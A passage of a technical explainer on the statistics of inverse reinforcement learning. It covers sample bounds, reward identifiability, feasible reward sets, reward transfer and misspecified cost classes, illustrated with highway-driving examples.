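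Maximum likelihood over the soft-optimal policies ignores this noise because it uses only the expert's choice of turn. Its effective dimension is d even with random transitions, which corresponds to βd above because its loss lacks the factor β. But the optimisation problem is generally not convex, so a search may get stuck. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute in this case.

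### When inverse reinforcement learning is maximum likelihood

With deterministic transitions and a fixed start state, the two methods are the same. For a soft-optimal policy, −β times the logarithm of an action's probability is V(s) − Q(s,a). With deterministic transitions, Q(s,a) is the reward for the step plus the value V of the next state. Adding up V(s_t) − r_t − V(s_{t+1}) along a run, all the intermediate values cancel and leave

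V(s₁) − (total reward of the run).

With a fixed start state, V(s₁) equals J*(θ), so this is the inverse reinforcement learning loss for the run. Minimising it over rewards gives the same policy as maximising the likelihood over the soft-optimal policies for those rewards.

With random transitions, the sum has an extra term at each step for the difference between the next state's actual and expected values. These terms average to zero over all possible runs but not over a finite set of recordings. So the methods agree in the limit of infinite data, but can disagree on any real dataset.

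The equivalence applies to language models that generate text without outside input. The state is the text so far, and an action appends a token (a word or part of one), so the state and action determine the next state. If we use the sampled prompts as the distribution of start states, entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning on example answers is maximum likelihood over the models that the candidate rewards produce. Supervised fine-tuning also maximises the likelihood of example answers. Because the objective is the same, any statistical advantage of inverse reinforcement learning here must come from a better choice of model class, such as one in which a few reward weights determine the whole policy.

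Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a converse that holds for any transitions. Maximum likelihood over a class of policies is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning with rewards equal to β times the logarithm of each policy's action probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning can thus be viewed as inverse reinforcement learning with a reward for each token.

If a model uses a search tool or talks with a person, the next state depends on both the model's token and the reply. The converse still holds, but the equivalence for a given class of rewards fails on finite data.

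### A small divergence and a small cost gap

The rate 1/m applies to the divergence and the squared error in the weights. The cost gap usually falls more slowly. Suppose a fair coin flip decides between two actions. After 10,000 demonstrations, the observed frequency of each action is typically off by 0.005. The KL divergence is then about 0.00005, but if the choice determines the cost of every later step and γ = 0.99, the gap is 0.5. With 1,000,000 demonstrations, the divergence falls to 0.0000005 but the gap falls only to 0.05.

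One of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two bounds on the gap substitutes the divergence h into Foster and colleagues' bound, √(Vh) + Bh. With h of order d/m, this bound falls as 1/√m unless V is very small. A soft-optimal expert takes every action with positive probability, so V is never exactly zero if its actions affect the reward.

The other way is to bound the gap directly, using the same argument as for the policy with the smallest worst gap. If the true reward belongs to the class, the gap is at most twice the largest estimation error over the class, plus β times the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies. The estimation error falls as 1/√m. With five actions and 100 steps, entropies can differ by up to 161, so β must be below about 0.0062 to keep the second term below 1. The learner can choose β of order 1/√m to keep the overall rate at 1/√m, or set β to zero if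 only the gap matters.

The direct bound allows the learner's runs to differ from the expert's in some respects. For example, two drivers can choose different lanes in traffic and still have the same expected cost under every candidate cost function.

This can make a large difference when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie on learners that, like behavioural cloning, use only recorded data without knowing the dynamics. If such a learner returns a smooth policy whose added noise has the same distribution in every state, its errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run in the worst case. A learner that knows the dynamics and matches the expert's expected rewards avoids that growth if the true reward is in its reward class and it can accurately estimate the expert's expected reward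 for every reward in that class.

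## What a small cost gap does not show

If the cost gap is near zero under every cost in C, the learner performs about as well as the expert under all of them, but we still don't know which cost the expert was minimising. A perfect copy of the expert has a gap of exactly zero under every candidate, so we can't use its gaps to choose between candidates. This matters to anyone who wants to use the recovered cost to infer the expert's aims or to plan in another environment.

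### Different costs, same behaviour

Any expert is optimal under the zero cost, but demonstrations can also fail to distinguish between costs that do rank policies. Suppose a driver on a quiet road never collides and never leaves the road. This driver is optimal under a cost on collisions, under a cost on time off the road, and under every mixture of the two. On a busier road, the car sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. Leaving is then optimal under the collision cost, while staying is optimal under the off-road cost. Even ten million drives on the quiet road can't show which the driver would choose.

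There is also a general recipe for changing a cost without changing behaviour. Choose any bounded function φ of the state, called a potential, and replace c by

c′(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[φ(next state)] − φ(s).

When we add up a run's discounted costs, the expected potential of every state after the first cancels out. Every policy's expected cost therefore changes by the same amount, −E[φ(s₀)], so all gaps and optimal policies stay the same.

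On the highway with γ = 0.99, let φ be 10 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere. Compared with c, c′ adds 9.9 to the cost of steering into the left lane, subtracts 0.1 for each further step there, and subtracts 10 for leaving it. With discounting, these amounts cancel exactly however long the car stays. So c′ leads to the same driving as c, even though someone reading c′ would think the driver had strong feelings about the left lane.

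### Estimating every compatible reward

Because more than one reward can fit the data, some researchers estimate the whole set of rewards that do. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this for runs of H steps, with rewards between −1 and 1 that may differ from step to step. A reward belongs to the feasible reward set if, in every state and at every step, no action does better than following the expert's policy.

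In terms of costs, every member of the set has the form

c_h(s, a) = penalty_h(s, a) + W_h(s) − E[W_{h+1}(next state)].

The penalty is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. The potential W can be any function of the state and step that is zero after the last step, as long as the costs stay between −1 and 1. So the expert's policy doesn't determine the potential or the size of the penalties for actions the expert doesn't take.

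Metelli and colleagues measure accuracy by the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets of rewards. For this distance to be at most ε, every reward in each set must be within ε of some reward in the other set at every state, action and step. Both directions are necessary. If only the estimated rewards had to be close to true ones, an estimate containing just the zero reward would count as accurate, even though it misses nearly all the rewards in the true set.

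The learner collects data by queries. In each query, it names a state, an action and a step, and receives a random next state and the expert's action in the named state. To get within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs on the order of

H³SA(ln(1/δ) + S)/ε²

queries, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Metelli and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, and that querying every state, action and step equally often is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

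The S inside the brackets comes from uniform convergence. For one fixed function W with values between −H and H, Hoeffding's inequality implies that on the order of H² ln(1/δ)/ε² queries are enough to estimate its expected value at the next state. The feasible set contains rewards built from every possible W, so the estimate has to be accurate for all of them at once. Checking the 2^S functions that equal H or −H in each state is enough, and a union bound over them adds S ln 2 to the logarithm. Multiplying by the SAH combinations of state, action and step gives the formula. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner can pool its queries across steps, which reduces H³ to H².

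The two bounds grow in the same way, but their constants differ. For 100 states, five actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the lower bound is about 8.5 million queries and the upper bound is about 3.9 trillion.

Restricting the rewards can make the set of rewards consistent with the expert's behavior harder to estimate. Suppose the expert's action leads to a state s₊ with probability slightly above ½ and otherwise to s₋, while the alternative leads to each with probability ½. If rewards depend only on the state, s₊ must have at least as high a reward as s₋. But a tiny error can put the estimated probability below ½ and reverse this condition. The reward with 1 at s₊ and −1 at s₋ is then at distance 1 from the estimated set, however small the error. When rewards can also depend on the action, adding a small bonus for the expert's action brings this reward back into the estimated set.

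Even an exact estimate of the feasible set contains the zero reward and all potential-based variants of the true reward, so someone still has to choose one reward from the set before planning.

### Why a query is not a demonstration

The 8.5 million queries can't be compared with the few hundred or few thousand expert trajectories in the finite-class theorem. A query is a single step taken wherever the learner chooses, while a trajectory is a whole run along the expert's path, so dividing the number of queries by H doesn't give an equivalent number of trajectories. For example, a learner with query access can ask what happens off the road, but a careful driver's recordings contain no steps there.

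The main theorems also assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so the queries in their bounds are only for estimating the transitions. Metelli and colleagues treat an unknown policy separately. If the expert is deterministic, one query for each state and step reveals its entire policy, which takes 2,000 queries in the example with 100 states and 20 steps. Trajectories can't reveal the entire policy if the expert never visits some of the states, no matter how many the learner sees.

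The finite-class theorem covers average costs over the runs that policies produce, so errors in rare states matter little. The Hausdorff distance, by contrast, counts an error in the rarest state as much as one in the most common state.

### Finding one reward that makes the expert optimal

A less ambitious goal is to find a single reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this problem for n states and k actions. They assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the learner knows the expert's policy, so the learner again uses the samples to estimate the transitions.

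A reward may make the expert's policy optimal under the estimated transitions but not under the true ones. To prevent this, Komanduru and Honorio require β-strict separability, which means that under some reward, with absolute values that sum to 1, the expert's action is better than every alternative in every state by at least β. They compare actions by the expected value of the next state, assuming the expert's policy is followed from there.

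The method picks the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values, r, among those whose estimated margin is at least 1 everywhere. Let η be the largest error in the estimated coefficients that turn a reward into a margin. The true margin of the chosen reward is then at least 1 − ηr. Dividing the separating reward by β − η gives a reward with an estimated margin of at least 1, so r is at most 1/(β − η). If η is at most β/2, then ηr is at most 1, so the true margin is nonnegative and the expert's policy is optimal under the chosen reward.

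In the published version, Komanduru and Honorio show that this works with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

(64/(αβ²)) × ( ((d−1)γ + 1)/(1−γ)² )² × ln(4nk/δ).

Here d is the largest number of possible next states for any state and action, and α is a lower bound on the chance of reaching any given state from the start state in one step. The number of samples grows without limit as β approaches zero. A learner rarely knows β, but it can afterwards calculate ηr using an upper bound on η and check that the result is at most 1.

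Komanduru and Honorio tested the method on random problems, 30 with five states and five actions and 30 with seven of each, with β about 0.0032. It succeeded in almost all trials at a sample size of order n² ln(nk)/β², while Ng and Russell's older linear-programming method did much worse. For seven states, this is about 19 million samples if the constant is 1, and at least 1.4 billion with the theorem's own constants at δ = 0.05. The discount factor γ was only 0.1, an effective horizon of 1.1 steps, so we can learn little about long-run planning from these tests. The factor 1/(1−γ)⁴ in the bound is about 1.5 at γ = 0.1 and 100 million at γ = 0.99.

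Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how few samples could be enough. They construct a finite set of problems with two actions and pair each problem with a reward that makes the expert's action optimal in that problem and in no other. Fano's inequality then implies that any method choosing among N equally likely rewards picks a wrong one with probability at least 1 − (I + ln 2)/ln N, where I is the amount of information the data contain about the right reward.

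When the margin shrinks with n at a particular rate, every method fails at least half the time with fewer than a constant times n ln n samples. The samples are steps of a single trajectory, although Metelli and colleagues describe them as separate trajectories. For seven states and β = 0.0032, a second version of the bound gives about 370 samples. The 2019 upper bound gives about a billion at the same failure probability, so the true requirement could be almost anywhere between the two. All five methods that Komanduru and Honorio tested succeeded in fewer than half the trials at sample sizes near or below the lower bound.

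### Learning from less skilled experts

Additional experts can narrow the set of feasible rewards even if they are not optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that one expert is optimal and that the learner knows an upper bound ξ on how suboptimal each of the others is. Their example is a racing team with recordings of professionals, test drivers and beginners.

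Suppose the optimal expert takes action A₁ in some state, a second expert takes A₂, and both then continue in the same way. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, we can infer from the optimal expert alone only that the reward for A₁ exceeds the reward for A₂ by between 0 and 1. If we also know that the second expert loses at most ξ = 0.2 relative to the optimal expert, the difference is at most 0.2. A smaller ξ gives a tighter limit, but the second expert adds information only by acting differently from the first. If it takes A₂ only one time in ten, the limit on the difference is ten times larger.

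Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set requires at least as many samples in the worst case as estimating the set for one expert, and can require many more when the other experts rarely take some of their actions. Uniform querying matches their lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, when the other experts are close enough to optimal. The learner also has to get ξ from a source other than the recordings, such as lap times.

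### Planning in a new environment

One reason to recover a cost rather than just a policy is to plan with it under new dynamics. Potential-based changes to the cost that are harmless in the original environment can then lead to a worse policy.

Take c′ from the left-lane example to a road where a crosswind pushes the car from the middle lane into the left lane on one step in ten. Under c′, holding the middle lane costs nothing extra, and steering back after a push earns 10. A learner that plans with c′ will choose to drive in the crosswind and collect the 10 again and again, even if some of the pushes cause a collision that costs 1. Under c, it would move to the sheltered right lane. (The problem arises because c′ contains the expected potential of the next state on the old road. A cost written in terms of the actual next state would still cancel.)

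Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study reward transfer for experts whose policies are partly random because of an entropy bonus. The probabilities of such an expert's actions reflect how strongly it prefers one to another, so complete knowledge of its policy determines the reward up to a potential. Two experts with the same reward but different dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant, and it then transfers to any environment. Their 2026 bound measures the error in reward weights with a curvature matrix, so errors that barely affect behaviour contribute little to the measured error.

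With finite data, this can go badly wrong. In an example with two states, the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first expert's environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second's, one action has a very small effect. The reward with its sign reversed fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a third environment where actions matter, a learner planning with the reversed reward tries to avoid the state it should seek. (The stated settings give a total discounted loss of about 1.1, including the entropy bonus, although the paper prints 4.81.)

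Each expert narrows the reward down to a flat region, such as a line, and the true reward lies where the two regions meet. If two lines are nearly parallel, a small shift in either one moves their crossing point a long way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with an angle θ between the experts' dynamics. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, the loss in any new environment is at most a constant times

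ε̂ / sin²(θ/2).

For small angles, halving θ requires ε̂ to be a quarter as large for the same guarantee. The number of demonstrations grows like 1/ε̂², so the learner needs 16 times as many.

With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and an entropy weight of 1, the constant that multiplies ε̂ in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula exceeds 10¹⁶ even at the most favourable angle. They stress that this is a worst-case condition. They also tested transfer in a grid world, using between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each of two experts, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the recovered reward then worked better both in a south wind and in a windless grid with relabelled actions.

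With a single expert, the error bound guarantees transfer only to similar dynamics. Part of the bound depends on how much the new dynamics differ from the old ones, not on the number of demonstrations, so it remains even with unlimited data.

### Choosing among rewards that fit

A designer with only one expert must still pick a policy for the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they choose. Some plan with any reward that fits, which works if it happens to be close to the true one. Others minimise the loss under the worst reward in a bounded part of the feasible set, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. A third approach minimises the average loss over the set.

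Averaging simplifies computation because a policy's expected reward is linear in the reward function. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the one that is optimal for the average reward, so the learner can compute that reward and plan with it as usual.

The result depends on how the designer weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some expert policies over others. For example, suppose one exit ends the trip and another leads to a choice between two roads. If we draw the reward for each action independently and uniformly, and γ is 0.9, the second exit is better about 62% of the time, because the higher of two random rewards tends to be high.

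Lazzati and Metelli instead propose weights that don't favour any expert policy in advance, and give an algorithm for estimating the average reward from recorded demonstrations. This is a reasonable way to decide without further information, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. More demonstrations improve the estimate of the average reward, but that average may still be far from the true reward.

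### When the true cost is outside the class

The guarantee on the learned policy assumes that the true cost belongs to C. If the true cost is only within ε_R of some member of C at every state and action, each of the two expected costs in the gap can be off by ε_R/(1−γ), which adds at most 2ε_R/(1−γ) to the error bound. More demonstrations and rollouts don't reduce this term, because it doesn't depend on m or n. Adding a constant to a cost doesn't change any gap, so we can choose the constant that makes ε_R smallest.

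For example, suppose C contains every weighting of two features, collisions and time off the road. Road workers are beside the right lane along the whole route. The expert always drives in the left lane to keep away from them, while the learner always drives in the right lane. Neither ever collides or leaves the road, so the cost gap is zero for every cost function in C. The empirical gap is also zero for any number of demonstrations.

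Suppose the true cost also includes 0.2 for each step spent next to the workers. With γ = 0.99, this adds nothing to the expert's total cost and 0.2 × 100 = 20 to the learner's. The bound, 2ε_R/(1−γ), is also 20. If we add a constant 0.1 to the matching cost in C, it differs from the true cost by 0.1 at every step, so ε_R is 0.1.

Every recording showed the expert in the left lane, but no cost in C depended on the lane, so the learner's objective did not reward copying that choice.

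### What a richer class costs

One response is to add features for possible side effects, which can take relatively few extra demonstrations. For weighted averages of the three highway features, with B = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, adding 100 possible side effects raises the number of demonstrations from 240 to 417. Thinking of the right side effects beforehand is harder.

A designer who doesn't want to guess can allow every cost on a finite set of states, but with 1,000 state-action pairs, the same accuracy then takes 34,842 demonstrations. A richer class can also make the learner less able to improve on the expert, for example when C contains both a feature and its negative.

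The learner can also copy the expert's behaviour instead of matching its costs. An accurate copy has a small gap under every cost function, including ones nobody thought of. In the roadworks example, a learner that cloned the expert would stay in the left lane. But learning an accurate copy can take many demonstrations when the policy class is large, as it is on Abbeel and Ng's grid.

Neither reply works if the state leaves out something that matters. Suppose the roadworks are present on half the steps, and the expert moves to the left lane only then. If the learner's state records the lane but not the workers, the learner may copy the expert's habit of using each lane half the time. It then drives next to the workers on a quarter of the steps, at a discounted cost of 5. The gap is still zero for collisions, time off the road and every cost that depends only on lane choice. The learner needs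 a better sensor or a different description of the state, which more recordings of the same kind don't provide.

### Assumptions about the recordings

More data of the same kind can't add a missing cost function to the class, make the old dynamics apply to a new road, make dependent recordings independent, or improve a poor demonstrator.

Suppose a drive costs 10 on a wet day and 0 on a dry day, and half of all days are wet. The expected cost is 5. If the designer records every drive on the same day, the average is either 10 or 0, so the error is 5 however many drives there are. If the drives were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee that 185 of them give an error of at most 1 with probability at least 0.95. Recording one drive on each of 185 independent days would meet that condition, because the sample size here is the number of independent days.

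The expert's quality also limits the learner. If the expert's expected cost is 8 above the best possible and the learner's gap is at most 1, the learner's expected cost could be as much as 9 above the best possible. More demonstrations can reduce the learner's gap but not the expert's excess cost of 8. The guarantee on the gap still holds, because it only compares the learner with the expert.

A poor demonstrator harms reward recovery more, because recovery methods usually assume that the expert is optimal. If a tired driver sometimes drifts onto the hard shoulder, every reward in the feasible set must make drifting as good as any other action in that situation. The true reward is therefore not in the set, and more recordings only make the estimate of the wrong set more precise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their transfer results to imperfect experts by adding an error term for how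 far the expert falls short of optimal. This term remains however many demonstrations the learner has.
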